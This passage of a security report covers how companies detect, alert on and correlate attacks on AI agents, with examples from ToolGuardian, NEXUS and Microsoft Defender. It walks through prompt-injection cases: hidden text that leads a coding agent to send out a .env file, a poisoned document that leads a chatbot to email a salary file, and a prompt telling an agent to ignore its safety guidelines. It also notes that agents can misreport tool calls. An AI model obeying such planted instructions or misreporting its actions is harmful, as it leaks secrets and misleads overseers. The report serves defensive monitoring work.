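A system can also learn what an agent usually does and flag departures from it. This requires a history of the agent's activity but no description of any attack. If a finance agent has emailed only suppliers for six months, a message to a private webmail account stands out even if nothing in its wording is suspicious.

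Sysdig examined three local agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, and found that all three keep a connection open to their language model and start a short-lived command shell each time the model calls a tool. In one recorded session, this cycle repeated five times in ten seconds. The pattern can help a security team recognise that an agent is running. It is less useful for spotting a hijacked agent, because an agent that opens a password file for an attacker may go through the same cycle as one that opens a source file for its user.

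Baselines built for people and ordinary programs also cause false alarms when applied to agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that coding agents trigger endpoint rules designed to catch human intruders. The agents install software, automate browsers and try another method when one fails, all of which an intruder might also do. A company could avoid some false alarms by teaching its system to treat such activity as normal for coding agents, but the system would then be more likely to miss a real intruder working through an agent.

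An agent chooses its steps separately for each task, so unusual behaviour may only mean that somebody has given it an unusual task. A baseline therefore works better for agents with narrow, repetitive work, such as the one that reads the invoice mailbox, than for a general assistant.

### Permitted actions in a harmful order

Some attacks consist entirely of steps the company allows. Ravindran, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Deochake, of SentinelOne, built ToolGuardian partly to catch these attacks. They wrote its policy in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a person states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them.

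In a worked example, an agent has two harmless tools. One reads records from a database, and the other updates project items on GitHub, a service where developers store code and track their work. ToolGuardian checks the tools before the agent may use them. Its policy rejects any tool that can both read sensitive data and communicate with the outside world. ToolGuardian admits both tools because the database tool only reads, and the GitHub tool can communicate but has no access to the records.

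The agent then starts a task that permits database access and project updates. When the agent reads customer records, ToolGuardian confirms that the task allows this capability and its effect. The GitHub update passes the same checks. If ToolGuardian examined only one call at a time, the agent could copy the records into a project item where outsiders might read them.

ToolGuardian stops this with a rule about the pair of steps. It classes the database read as a source of sensitive data and the GitHub update as a route out of the company. The rule denies a workflow if the source comes before the route out, unless the policy contains an exception for that transfer. In the example, the read comes first and no exception exists, so ToolGuardian blocks the workflow even though both steps were permitted.

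The rule, in the abridged form that Ravindran and Deochake print, checks the order of the steps, not the contents of the GitHub update. It would therefore catch an agent that had paraphrased the records to disguise them, but it would also block an agent that looked up a customer and then marked an unrelated project item as finished, unless somebody had written an exception. A more exact rule would have to trace the data between steps, which is difficult when a language model may have summarised or reworded it.

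ToolGuardian decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, 12 with a single call and eight with a multi-step workflow. Ravindran and Deochake caution that the set is small and that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. Their comparison with a weakened policy is more informative. When they removed the reasoning about combinations from a version written in ordinary Python code, it still judged every single call correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows.

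Netzilo (2026), a security vendor, says its product also checks sequences of actions, by building a graph of an agent's tool calls, file reads and network requests and looking for chains of steps that seem harmless individually. It has published its detection rules. PRISM instead keeps a running risk score, which rises with each suspicious sign and falls as old signs expire. As the score rises, PRISM first warns the model about untrusted instructions, then blocks high-risk tools, and eventually stops the agent from starting other agents. A score like this could suit the public chatbot in Microsoft's scenario, where no single question would justify a block.

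### How NEXUS combines four kinds of evidence

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods and gives enough detail for readers to follow a decision from start to finish. NEXUS examines a plan before the agent carries out any of it. The plan lists each step's tool and inputs, the permissions it requires, its likely side effects and its estimated cost. It also marks steps that are irreversible or involve sensitive data.

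Nine fixed rules cover the plan as a whole:

- missing permissions
- irreversible actions
- access to sensitive data
- network access
- spending beyond a budget
- suspicious patterns
- ambiguous changes to security settings
- operations with a very broad scope, such as deleting every file that matches a wildcard
- privileged actions prompted by untrusted input

An argument inspector searches the inputs for credentials, sensitive file paths and database fields, and suspicious web addresses. Each finding from the rules or the inspector has a severity, from low to critical.

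NEXUS also uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1 from nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost, the number of network steps and whether it deletes anything. The researchers calibrated the score to serve as a probability, so roughly 80% of the plans that score about 0.8 should be unsafe. NEXUS then works down the following list and takes the first decision that applies.

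| What NEXUS has found | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation and a risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation and a lower risk score | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Send the plan back for revision |
| None of these, but a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
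| Anything else | Allow |

The main test used 128 artificial plans. NEXUS flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. The reported F1 score is 0.949, where 1 is perfect, although these counts give about 0.965. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged plans that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe plans that are flagged. The reported F1 for the nine rules alone is also 0.949. The risk score helped NEXUS choose between blocking a plan and asking for confirmation. It changed 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly, and raised the share of plans that received the right one of the four decisions from 37% to 64%.

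These figures need some caution because the researchers generated the plans from nine templates, and they describe results of this kind as upper bounds. They also report 300 plans for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing, a total of 491, although the collection contains only 428. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, some plans must have been used for more than one purpose, which could inflate the results. The argument inspector's contribution is also unclear. Hossain and colleagues credit it with a large improvement in detecting access to sensitive data, but they say the rules alone made the same safe-or-unsafe decisions as the full system.

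Session memory made the clearest difference. The researchers wrote 120 conversations, 95 of which built up to an unsafe action over several turns. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then posts the contents to an outside address. NEXUS missed all 95 unsafe actions when it judged each turn separately. It caught all of them once it kept a record of the sensitive items exposed, the permissions used, the repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. It raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless conversations. The researchers wrote the attacks with these failures in mind and haven't yet tested the memory on conversations from real use.

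NEXUS performed worse on data from other sources. On R-Judge, a public collection of agent records, its F1 was 0.861, against 0.849 for the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, its F1 fell to 0.591, and about half of the requests it flagged were harmless. The two requests in a pair often use the same tools, and the researchers had left the wording of the requests out of the plans that NEXUS examined, so it had almost no information to tell them apart.

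The researchers also compared NEXUS with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 200 examples written to avoid the vocabulary of the rules. GPT-4o scored 0.956 and NEXUS 0.881. GPT-4o took about 1,200 milliseconds per decision, which would miss Copilot Studio's one-second deadline, while NEXUS typically took 0.2 milliseconds. A faster model might meet the deadline, but the comparison shows why a vendor might accept a less accurate but faster check.

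### Fixed policy or learned detection

With a fixed policy, a company can find out in advance what the system will do, and an analyst who questions a block can find the rule responsible, correct it and test the correction. Using a model to judge actions offers less certainty. ToolGuardian also tested this approach, using the open model gpt-oss-120b on its 20 scenarios. The model decided all of them correctly when its prompt contained the full policy. When the prompt had the same facts but not the explicit rules, the model refused four legitimate workflows and allowed a harmful one.

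Ravindran and Deochake found that running the policy's rules took negligible time, but designing them, adding exceptions for legitimate work and checking the results took considerable effort. They also warn that a predictable policy can still be wrong. If its author forgot to forbid a particular combination, the policy will allow it every time, and an attacker who discovers the gap can rely on it.

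The case for learned detection is strongest for attacks that the policy's author didn't foresee, and for requests where only the meaning separates harm from ordinary work. The two requests in an AgentHarm pair use identical tools, so no rule about tool names can distinguish them, but a model that reads the requests might. However, the model can err unpredictably and may not give a reliable reason for its decision. Detectors in general also do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

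A fixed policy seems better wherever a company can state the limit plainly, because a model adds little to a rule such as "this agent never emails outside the company". Most agents also do work that nobody can specify so precisely, so products combine fixed policies with models. Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents* (2026) describes how Cisco gives agents narrow, short-lived permissions, enforces them through a tool gateway, and monitors the intent behind agents' requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a fast filter like NEXUS alongside a language model as judge, so that the slower model doesn't have to examine every call.

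The effect of a wrong learned risk estimate depends on how the product uses it. AIRGuard's estimate can only make a decision stricter, so a mistake may interrupt legitimate work but can't authorise a forbidden action. In NEXUS, a low risk score can turn a block into a request for confirmation. This spares users some unnecessary blocks, but if the score is wrong, the last safeguard is a person who may approve the action without reading the request.

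Vendors are also using language models to make policies easier to write. In Cisco's Policy Studio, a customer describes a threat in ordinary language and uploads any relevant company policies. An agent asks follow-up questions and uses the answers to refine the policy. This could help a company with no one who can write detection rules, although someone still needs to test whether the finished policy blocks what the company intended.

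## When does a block become an alert?

A security product must return its verdict on a tool call immediately to the harness, platform or gateway that requested it. It separately creates a record for the security team. Depending on the type of record, an analyst may see the block within minutes or find it only by searching.

### Logs, behaviour records, alerts and incidents

A log records every event, harmless or not. Defender logs the activity of Agent 365 agents in a table called `CloudAppEvents`. According to Microsoft, the table has separate entry types for starting an agent, querying its language model and running a tool.

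A block can be in a log but hard to find. Verboon's *Copilot Defender Threat Protection* gives a query from May 2026 that finds blocked agent actions in another table, `CopilotActivity`. The block appears there as an item named "Block" in the list of resources the agent accessed, and the query has to extract the detection's name from a sentence of text. An analyst who didn't know this would probably miss the block.

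A behaviour record describes a notable event that does not by itself need an analyst's attention. Microsoft presents these records as a way to raise fewer alerts about generic anomalies. Defender stores each record's title, description, time and user account in a table called `BehaviorInfo`. A companion table lists the agents, tools and other items involved. Analysts can search both tables or write a custom detection, which is a rule that raises an alert when certain records appear.

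An alert goes into the analysts' queue with a severity, and somebody is expected to open it. An incident groups related alerts into one case. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced six built-in rules for low-priority endpoint alerts, some of which downgrade an alert to a behaviour record. The event then leaves the open queue and creates no incident, but analysts can still search for it.

Other vendors have a similar middle level. Elastic's *M365 Defender Alerts Signal (UAL)* describes a "building block" rule that takes in Defender's alerts as events for analysts to search and combine with other evidence.

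### The "Suspicious AI prompt injection" alert

On a laptop, Defender raises an alert with this name when it detects an injection at one of the agent's hooks. The blog author pisinger lists questions such an alert should answer, including what content entered the agent's context and what the agent was about to do. The table gives illustrative answers to questions of this kind for the coding agent that fetched a web page with a hidden order to leak the .env file.

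| Field | Entry in the example | Use to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code | Finding other laptops that run the same agent |
| User | The developer's account | Knowing whom to ask about the task, and whose permissions the agent had |
| Session | An ID for the conversation | Retrieving the agent's earlier steps |
| Tool | The tool that fetches web pages | Knowing how the text reached the agent |
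| Inputs | The address of the documentation page | Checking who else has opened the page |
| Triggering content | The hidden order to read .env and send it away | Judging whether the detection is correct, and searching for the same text elsewhere |
| Verdict | Prompt injection, high severity | Deciding how soon to investigate |
| Mode | Block | Knowing whether the action went ahead |
| Device | The laptop's name | Finding other activity on the same machine |
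| Process tree | A terminal window started Claude Code | Tracing any programs that the agent started |

Microsoft says the alert shows the type of detection, its severity, the affected agent, the process tree and recommended actions. A separate Microsoft announcement also lists the session's context and details of the threat. Microsoft doesn't say in either place that the alert includes the full hidden text or the tool's exact inputs. A buyer should check for both in a trial, because the process tree can't show what led the agent to act.

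In block mode, Defender sets an alert's severity from Low to Critical according to the assessed risk, but in audit mode the severity is always Informational. So if an agent on a laptop in audit mode sends the .env file to an attacker, the alert ranks below one for a failed attempt on a laptop in block mode. Microsoft does this so that the team can review what Defender would have blocked without treating it as an active threat. This is sensible for false alarms, but any real attack among the Informational alerts has succeeded, so somebody has to read them promptly during the trial. The team should also check that no built-in tuning rule removes these alerts from the queue.

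One block can produce two alerts. Appel, who writes about Microsoft security, told Claude Code, as a test, to ignore its safety guidelines. Defender blocked the prompt, and the portal showed both a "Suspicious AI prompt injection" alert and an alert that Defender had prevented "PromptInjection" malware. The underlying detection name began with "Trojan", although the test involved no malicious file. An analyst who opened only the malware alert might waste time searching the laptop for a malicious file.

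### The change of 1 July 2026

Until July 2026, Agent 365's real-time rules raised an alert when they flagged an action, whether they blocked it or only audited it. Microsoft told customers that from 1 July these alerts would become behaviour records in `BehaviorInfo`. The events would remain searchable, but would reach an analyst's queue only if the customer wrote a rule to put them there.

Existing block rules stopped blocking on the same day. To resume blocking, a company had to define its rules again on a new policies page. Microsoft opened that page on 1 July, so administrators could not enter the rules beforehand, and even a well-prepared company would have had a gap in blocking while somebody entered them.

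A company that missed the notice lost blocking as well as alerts. If a tool call was about to leak a password, the old rule would have blocked it and raised an alert. The default rule only records, so the call could succeed and leave only a behaviour record that no analyst was watching for. The agents would have worked normally, so employees had no reason to report a problem.

Companies also had to rebuild any automated response that started from the old alerts, such as a script that opened a ticket after each block. In September, Microsoft (2026) announced a similar change that shows why. From 12 October, alerts from its data loss prevention product, which looks for confidential data leaving a company, would become behaviour records in Defender by default. Software that requests these alerts through Microsoft's alerts interface no longer receives them and has to run a search query instead.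 Administrators can switch this off, and the alerts still appear in Purview, Microsoft's data protection portal. But if an Agent 365 agent tried to email a salary file, a company that kept the defaults might have two records of the attempt and no alert from either product in its Defender queue.

After the July change, a block no longer guaranteed an alert, but a blocked action could still lead to one if Defender's log analysis separately found something suspicious. Defender analyses Agent 365's activity logs shortly after events occur, and Microsoft said the resulting "near-real-time" alerts would continue.

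Customers needed an Agent 365 licence for these features from the same date. Microsoft also replaced the table that lists a company's agents and told customers to update their saved searches. The new table is named `AgentInfo` in the notice, but `AgentsInfo` in Microsoft's June release notes and in the queries that Trent and Appel publish. A security team that took the name from the notice would probably have updated its searches incorrectly.

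Microsoft's notice is less clear about Copilot Studio. It says that real-time protection through Defender for Cloud Apps, Microsoft's product for monitoring online services, "remains unchanged" and that customers don't need to do anything. But it also lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio among the features that companies without an Agent 365 licence would lose. Both statements can be true if the blocking method stayed the same but the licence became compulsory. Microsoft's July release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), support this reading. They describe the security features that come with an Agent 365 licence and list connecting Copilot Studio for real-time protection as one of the set-up steps.

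### The position by December 2026

According to Microsoft's June overview of AI security, Defender reports blocked actions in alerts. This was true of Agent 365 until 1 July. Trent, whose guide covers the new policies page, says that Defender records both audited and blocked actions as behaviours. Appel's guide, which was online in late November, still describes an alert in both audit and block modes for local agents. Defender therefore probably had three different ways of reporting these actions by December.

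| Where Defender checks the action | What a flagged action produces |
|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, through Defender for Cloud Apps | An alert, if the Microsoft 365 connector is on |
| The Agent 365 tool gateway | A behaviour record, whether Defender blocks or only audits the action |
| Hooks in a local agent | An alert, in both block and audit mode |

A company that uses all three can't count alerts to judge how often attackers target its agents. If the same poisoned document reached a Copilot Studio agent and an agent behind the gateway, and Defender blocked both, only the Copilot Studio block would be certain to appear in the queue.

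### Should every block raise an alert?

The main argument for recording most blocks without an alert is that the action has already failed, a point Cohen makes about Copilot Studio. Analysts who review failed attacks have less time for attacks still under way. Many blocks may also be false alarms, which would make each alert less useful.

But a block shows only that one attempt failed. The poisoned document is still in the company's files, and another agent may read it an hour later through a route that nobody checks. Failed attempts can serve as an early warning, as David C suggests, but a behaviour record provides that warning only if somebody searches for it. Alerts also help analysts notice a mistake, such as a blocked payroll email, and correct the rule.

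With a custom detection, a company can combine the two approaches by recording every block but raising an alert only in cases it considers serious, such as repeated blocks involving the same document or any block on an agent that pays suppliers. Cohen says that, at least for Copilot Studio, Defender automatically flags sustained activity from the same actor or technique.

Writing such a detection takes skill. Trent publishes a query meant to show which tool calls Defender audited or blocked, but it matches tool calls to Defender's records only by the user's account. If an employee's agents made 200 tool calls in a week and Defender blocked one, the query would list the block beside all 200, and the analyst would have to compare times to find the blocked call. Trent's other queries search record titles for words such as "agent" and "tool", so they could miss an agent-related record whose title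 contains none of those words. He advises customers to adjust the queries after seeing their own data.

Recording most blocks without raising alerts is therefore a good policy for a company with people who write and maintain detections. In a company without them, nobody will read the records, so an alert for every block would be safer until there were too many to handle. An audited action that went ahead deserves an alert more than a blocked one, because it may already have caused harm. However, Agent 365 treats both alike, and the severity levels on laptops rank the audited action lower.

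### Blocking without the connector

A company can also lose its alerts by accident. If the Microsoft 365 connector is off, Copilot Studio keeps blocking actions but no alerts appear. *Control 1.8*, judeper's community guide to securing Copilot Studio agents, explains that records of the agents' activity travel through the connector, while the check before each tool call uses a separate connection.

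The set-up page could give administrators false confidence. Once they link Copilot Studio to Defender, the real-time protection section shows a green "Connected" status, but the connector has its own status, which they have to check separately. One administrator manages Copilot Studio's environments and another manages Defender, so each could finish their own part and assume the other had dealt with the alerts.

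The easiest way to find such a fault is to trigger a harmless block and see whether the alert arrives. Microsoft provides a test prompt for local agents. One reader of Appel's guide wrote that he had switched everything on and used the prompt but got no alert. He didn't say whether Defender had blocked the prompt. That is the next thing to check, because a failed block and a missing alert have different causes.

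### Shared formats for agent events

Many companies use a SIEM from one vendor, agents from several others and a separate product to check the agents' actions. If each product names the same field differently, a detection rule written for one product's records finds nothing in another's. Shared formats standardize these names.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its conventions for generative AI define fields, prefixed `gen_ai`, for details such as the model, operation and tool. Trent's queries read `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.operation.name` from Defender's raw logs. He doesn't mention OpenTelemetry, but both names match its conventions. For a tool's inputs he uses `gen_ai.tool.parameters`, whereas the OpenTelemetry name in late 2025 was `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. A SIEM rule that relied on the OpenTelemetry name would miss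 the inputs in those logs. The project still labelled the conventions "in development" then, so it could rename fields.

These conventions mostly describe what an agent did. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, is better suited to describing what a security product concluded. It reached version 1.0 in 2023 and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2024. It has an event type for detections and fields that show whether a security product allowed or blocked an action. A company could use OpenTelemetry's names for the HR chatbot's attempt to send an email and OCSF's for Defender's decision to stop it. The company would still have to link the two records, for example through a shared session ID.

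A common format helps only if the record leaves the product that created it. Elastic's rule collects events that Microsoft has classed as alerts. A block in the Agent 365 gateway now produces only a behaviour record, which presumably wouldn't trigger the rule, so a company that uses Elastic would have to fetch those records itself.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The content that triggered an alert is one of the alert's most useful parts, but keeping it means storing what employees and agents wrote. An employee who asks the HR chatbot about parental leave may reveal a pregnancy she hasn't announced at work. If a hidden instruction in a document triggers an alert and the company stores the whole conversation, its security analysts may be able to read her question.

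The records can also contain the secrets that the check was meant to protect. One of Trent's queries searches the stored tool calls for words such as "password" and "api_key" to find possible leaks. It could show real passwords to anyone with permission to run it. Blocking the tool call keeps the password from the attacker but may leave another copy of it in the log.

Microsoft says the records it collects from Agent 365 agents may include a session's inputs and outputs, depending on how the developer has set up the agent's reporting. It keeps these records for up to 30 days, and keeps agent inventories and data shared with Defender XDR for up to 180 days. It stores data from companies in the European Union and the UK in the EU. It stores everyone else's in the United States, and customers can't move it later. Defender may also share the data with other Microsoft products that the customer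 has licensed. Microsoft says it doesn't use customer data to train generative AI foundation models without the customer's documented instructions.

The 30-day limit protects employees but can hinder an investigation. If an analyst discovers in March that someone planted a document in January, the conversations in which agents first read it may be gone. A company can copy the records to a system that keeps them for years, but that system would also keep the employee's question about parental leave.

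The obvious remedy is to store less text. OpenTelemetry advises developers not to record prompts and responses unless the user of the software opts in, and CrowdStrike lets its Copilot Studio customers store only metadata. The record then shows that the HR chatbot tried to email an outside address, but not the hidden text that prompted it, so an analyst may be unable to tell an attack from a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for flagged actions, remove passwords and keys from it, and restrict who can read it. This would still expose some innocent employees, because every false alarm would preserve a harmless conversation.

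## How are agent alerts joined with endpoint, identity and cloud signals?

An alert from a coding agent's hook covers one step on one laptop. To find out whether an attacker got anything, an analyst needs other records of the same attack, such as the connection that carried the data out, a later sign-in with a stolen password, and the files somebody then read in the cloud. Several products write these records, and many of the records don't mention the agent. Security teams call joining them correlation. Software or an analyst looks for an identifier that two records share or, failing that, for events close enough in time and kind to be connected.

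### Identifiers that two records can share

| Identifier | What it can link | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | An agent's inventory entry and its tool calls | Different systems give the same agent different IDs |
| User account ID | Activity on a laptop, in email and in the cloud | An agent may share its user's account |
| Session ID | The prompts and tool calls of one conversation | Operating-system and cloud records usually lack it |
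| Device ID | An agent, its programs and its connections on one machine | An attacker can use stolen data from another machine |
| Process ID | An agent and the programs it started | Computers reuse the numbers, so a match also needs the device and the start time |
| Access token (the temporary pass issued at sign-in) | A sign-in and the requests that follow it | Not every log records which token a request used |
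| Network address | Activity from the same place, or to the same server | Many people can share an address, and attackers change theirs |

No single identifier covers a whole attack, so events have to be linked one step at a time. A session ID links a suspicious web page to the tool call that followed it. The device and process IDs link that tool call to a network connection. If one link is missing, the analyst sees two cases that look unrelated.

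Devicebase's *AI Agent Protection (Preview)* (2025), a copy of a Microsoft release note, says that alerts and incidents in Microsoft Defender now have a dedicated agent entity. An entity is something an alert concerns, such as a user, a device or a mailbox, so analysts can now match alerts by agent as well.

### How Defender builds an incident

Defender compares each new alert with others from the same period. Microsoft says Defender adds the alert to an existing incident if the two are "sufficiently related", and opens a new incident if the alert is sufficiently unusual. Defender then keeps comparing incidents and merges those that seem to belong to one attack. It may merge incidents that share an entity, file, process or email sender, happen close together in time, or fit a typical sequence, such as a click on a malicious link soon after a phishing email. Microsoft also mentions attackers'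 network addresses, and a user or device that triggers several alerts within the "correlation window".

Microsoft doesn't disclose its exact criteria for joining alerts or the length of the time window it uses. If the window is short, the upload of a poisoned document would not be joined to an agent's reading of it days later, but a longer window would pull in more unrelated alerts.

Zou (2025), in *Start Secure and Stay Secure on your AI Agent Journey*, says that Defender automatically makes such connections for blocked tool calls in Copilot Studio. The HR chatbot case would be hard to connect because the blocked email is linked to the employee who asked about parental leave, while an odd sign-in would be linked to the person who uploaded the document. Only the document connects the two events, so matching them depends on whether the alert identifies it.

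Merging incidents wrongly can hide one attack inside another. Two attackers may use the same commercial VPN and so share an address, or a developer's laptop may produce one serious alert and several harmless ones in the same afternoon. When Defender merges two incidents, it moves all the alerts from one into the other and closes the empty one. Analysts can move individual alerts back out, and administrators can exclude a detection rule from correlation.

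Microsoft's published rules for merging incidents can also cause missed links. Defender doesn't merge two incidents if one is closed, if different people are handling them, if analysts have classified them differently, or if the result would contain too many entities. A company can also forbid merges between groups of devices. These rules protect work that analysts have already done. But if two analysts are handling separate incidents from the same attack, the incidents stay separate until someone notices the connection, removes the obstacle and merges them by hand.

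How a company stores its logs can also keep related alerts apart. Microsoft Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, keeps data in workspaces, and Defender joins its own alerts only with those from the primary workspace. If the team that runs the company's cloud servers uses a secondary workspace, its alerts stay separate from Defender's laptop alerts. A block at the Agent 365 gateway presumably also stays outside any incident by default, because it produces a behaviour record and Defender's correlation engine groups only alerts.

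Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint software, publishes a rule that combines endpoint alerts with records of program launches to find alerts that come from a coding agent or from something the agent started. The rule identifies agents by program names such as `claude`, `cursor` and `codex`, and rates a match as critical. Customers can read the rule to see why it connected two records, which Microsoft's customers can't do with Defender. However, the rule will miss agents that are too new to be on its list of names.

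### The stolen .env file in three sets of records

Microsoft's example of the coding agent and the .env file ends when Defender blocks the leak. If the laptop were in audit mode instead, Defender would raise an Informational alert and let the agent continue. The table shows how the theft could proceed from there. The times and technical details are illustrative, and the last two rows are a hypothetical continuation in which the attacker uses the stolen data.

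| Time | Event | Source of the record | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Claude Code fetches a web page that contains the hidden order | Alert from the agent's hook | Agent, session, user, device |
| 14:02:16 | Claude Code starts a command shell, which reads .env | Endpoint records of processes and files | Process, parent process, user, device |
| 14:02:17 | The shell starts curl, a program for transferring data, which posts the contents to an outside address | Endpoint records of processes and connections | Process, parent process, device, destination address |
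| 14:31 (hypothetical) | Somebody signs in as the company's test application, using a secret from .env | Identity records, in `EntraIdSpnSignInEvents` | Application account, source address |
| 14:34 (hypothetical) | The application account requests the access keys for a store of customer files | Cloud records, in `CloudAuditEvents` | Application account, source address, file store |

The endpoint records are fairly easy to join because they share a device, and the process records show that Claude Code started the shell, which then started curl. An analyst can follow this chain from the hidden instruction to the outside address. The chain would be weaker if the agent had opened .env with a built-in file tool. No shell would have started, so evidence of the read would depend on whether the endpoint software logs ordinary file reads.

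The sign-in at 14:31 is much harder to connect with the theft. The attacker used an account that belongs to an application, which Entra calls a service principal, so the record doesn't contain the developer's ID. He used his own computer, so the laptop's ID is missing too. His address matches the one that received the file only if he used the same machine for both. The only other link is the secret, which a well-designed log doesn't store. Defender could easily produce two separate incidents that don't look urgent, one about a suspicious web page and one about an unusual sign-in by a test application.

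An analyst can make the connection by asking the developer which accounts had credentials in `.env`, then searching for sign-ins by those accounts since 14:02. If the file had contained the developer's own password, the sign-in would be in a different table, `EntraIdSignInEvents`, under the developer's ID, and Defender could match on that user. If the stolen key worked without a sign-in, the analyst would have only the cloud record.

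Closing an incident early can also keep related alerts apart. An analyst might open the Informational alert at 14:20, decide that nothing happened and close the incident. When the sign-in raises a new incident at 14:31, Defender won't merge it with the closed one.

Shteinberg describes an exposure map that could help before an attack. Defender links each local agent to its device, the identity associated with that device, and the cloud resources that identity can reach. A security team can also search for agents that run in auto-approve mode under an identity with access to production systems. The map might not include the test application, though, because its secret is only a line of text in a file on the laptop.

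### Searching for an agent's tool calls

Analysts can search the raw records without waiting for Defender to group alerts. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* recommends this when something looks wrong but matches no detection rule, or when an analyst needs every step an agent took in a certain period. The tool calls are in `CloudAppEvents`, and the agents' names and settings are in the inventory table, `AgentsInfo`.

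The following query lists a week of tool calls with the name of the agent that made each one. It is shortened and adapted from KQL Search's *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info*, which Robbe Van den Daele wrote in July 2026.

```kusto
let guid = @"[0-9a-fA-F]{8}(-[0-9a-fA-F]{4}){3}-[0-9a-fA-F]{12}";
let agents = AgentsInfo
    | summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AgentId
    | where Platform != "LocalAgents"
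    | extend LinkId = tolower(extract(guid, 0, tostring(ObservabilityID)))
    | where isnotempty(LinkId)
    | project AgentName = Name, EntraAgentID, LinkId;
CloudAppEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(7d)
| where ActionType in ("ExecuteToolBySDK", "ExecuteToolByGateway",
                       "ExecuteToolByMCPServer")
| extend LinkId = tolower(extract(guid, 0, tostring(RawEventData.PlatformAgentId)))
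| join kind=inner agents on LinkId
| project Timestamp, AgentName, EntraAgentID, AccountObjectId, IPAddress, ActionType
```

Microsoft warns that `AgentsInfo` holds several snapshots of each agent, so the query keeps only the latest. The inventory stores the agent's ID as `ObservabilityID`, and the activity records store it as `PlatformAgentId`, inside a column that contains the original event. Either value may have other text around the ID, so the query extracts the 36-character ID from both before comparing them.

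The `join` line keeps only tool calls that match an agent in the inventory. If an agent's `ObservabilityID` is empty, the query drops its tool calls without an error message, and an analyst might conclude that the agent did nothing. Van den Daele's longer version uses a second field on each side of the join when the first is empty, which suggests he had run into this problem.

Neither version would find the coding agent in the .env case, because both leave out local agents. KQL Search has a separate query for those, *Hunt for local AI Agent activity with Agent Info*. It looks up the agent's inventory ID in a third table, `ExposureGraphNodes`, to get the different ID that the activity records use. It can return only activity that reached `CloudAppEvents`. The shell and curl activity would be in the endpoint records, which need another search by device and time.

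### When an agent looks like its user

The `AccountObjectId` in the results may belong to a person even though an agent made the call, because a local agent usually works through the account of whoever started it. On the laptop, an analyst can still tell the two apart from the process tree, which shows whether Claude Code or the developer's own terminal window started a program. Cloud records may not show this difference. If an agent deletes a SharePoint folder with the developer's account, the record contains the developer's ID and the laptop's address, as it would if she had deleted the folder herself.

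Microsoft's *CloudAppEvents* describes a table with some columns that might help match agent alerts to cloud activity. `UserAgent` describes the program that made a request, but the program supplies that description itself and can falsify it. `OAuthAppId` identifies an application registered with Entra. That works if the agent has its own registration, but not if it uses a session the developer has already opened in another program. `UncommonForUser` lists details that are unusual for the account, though little may count as unusual after a few months of agent activity under the developer's name.

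If analysts confuse an agent's actions with those of the employee using it, an innocent employee may have to explain something that a poisoned web page caused, and an employee who did something wrong can blame the agent.

Microsoft's remedy is Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own identity. Microsoft says that companies can assign each agent a sponsor, manage its identity from creation to retirement, and apply conditional access policies, which set the circumstances in which an account may sign in. Forrester's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* describes the product as a way to register agents and list all those in an organisation. If the HR chatbot sends email under its own identity, the chatbot appears in the record as the sender, rather than the employee who asked about parental leave. The SOC could also disable the chatbot's access without locking her out of her account.

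The inventory table has columns for the agent's Entra identity and for its blueprint, the template from which Entra created that identity. An analyst who finds one hijacked agent can look for others with the same blueprint, which may share its weaknesses. The analyst should also check the `ToolsAuthenticationType` column, which summarises how the agent authenticates, before assuming that the agent's actions will appear under its own name.

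Giving an agent its own identity doesn't show who gave it instructions. If hidden text in a document makes the HR chatbot email the salary file, the chatbot's sign-in and its permission to send email are both genuine. The analyst still needs the conversation and the document to tell a planted instruction from an employee's request. An agent identity also doesn't help much when a developer installs a coding agent on her laptop and runs it under her own account.

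Attackers can also take over a user's account instead of tampering with the agent. Microsoft describes an attack that begins with device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a code that signs the attacker in to her account. The attacker gains control of a developer's GitHub account and can then misuse GitHub Copilot CLI through it. Knowing which actions were the agent's wouldn't expose this attack, because the agent's instructions come from the right account. Microsoft's new detections therefore look for suspicious activity in the identity records.

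### Why the agent's log is not enough

An agent's log records the tool calls the agent requested, and the operating system records what the computer then did. Help Net Security reports an early finding from Sysdig that about seven processes run for every action an agent logs. The report gives no sample size, and the ratio surely varies between tasks. One action can lead to several processes because programs start other programs. A request to run a project's tests, for example, may start a shell, which starts a test program, which starts several copies of itself.

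Security software adds its own processes. pisinger found that Defender had set up five hooks for GitHub Copilot CLI on his machine, each of which used PowerShell to run `DefenderAgentScan.exe`. An analyst who didn't recognise that name might spend time investigating Defender.

A difference in number is therefore normal, but records that disagree about what happened may be a sign of attack. If an agent's log records that it read a project's instructions and the kernel recorded an upload to an unknown address, one of the two records is incomplete or false. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, calls such a disagreement a detection in itself. He argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite its interactions with the system, so its log is useful context and "not evidence". Sysdig sells kernel monitoring, and Degioanni undervalues the agent's log, which may contain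 the reason for an action when the kernel's records don't.

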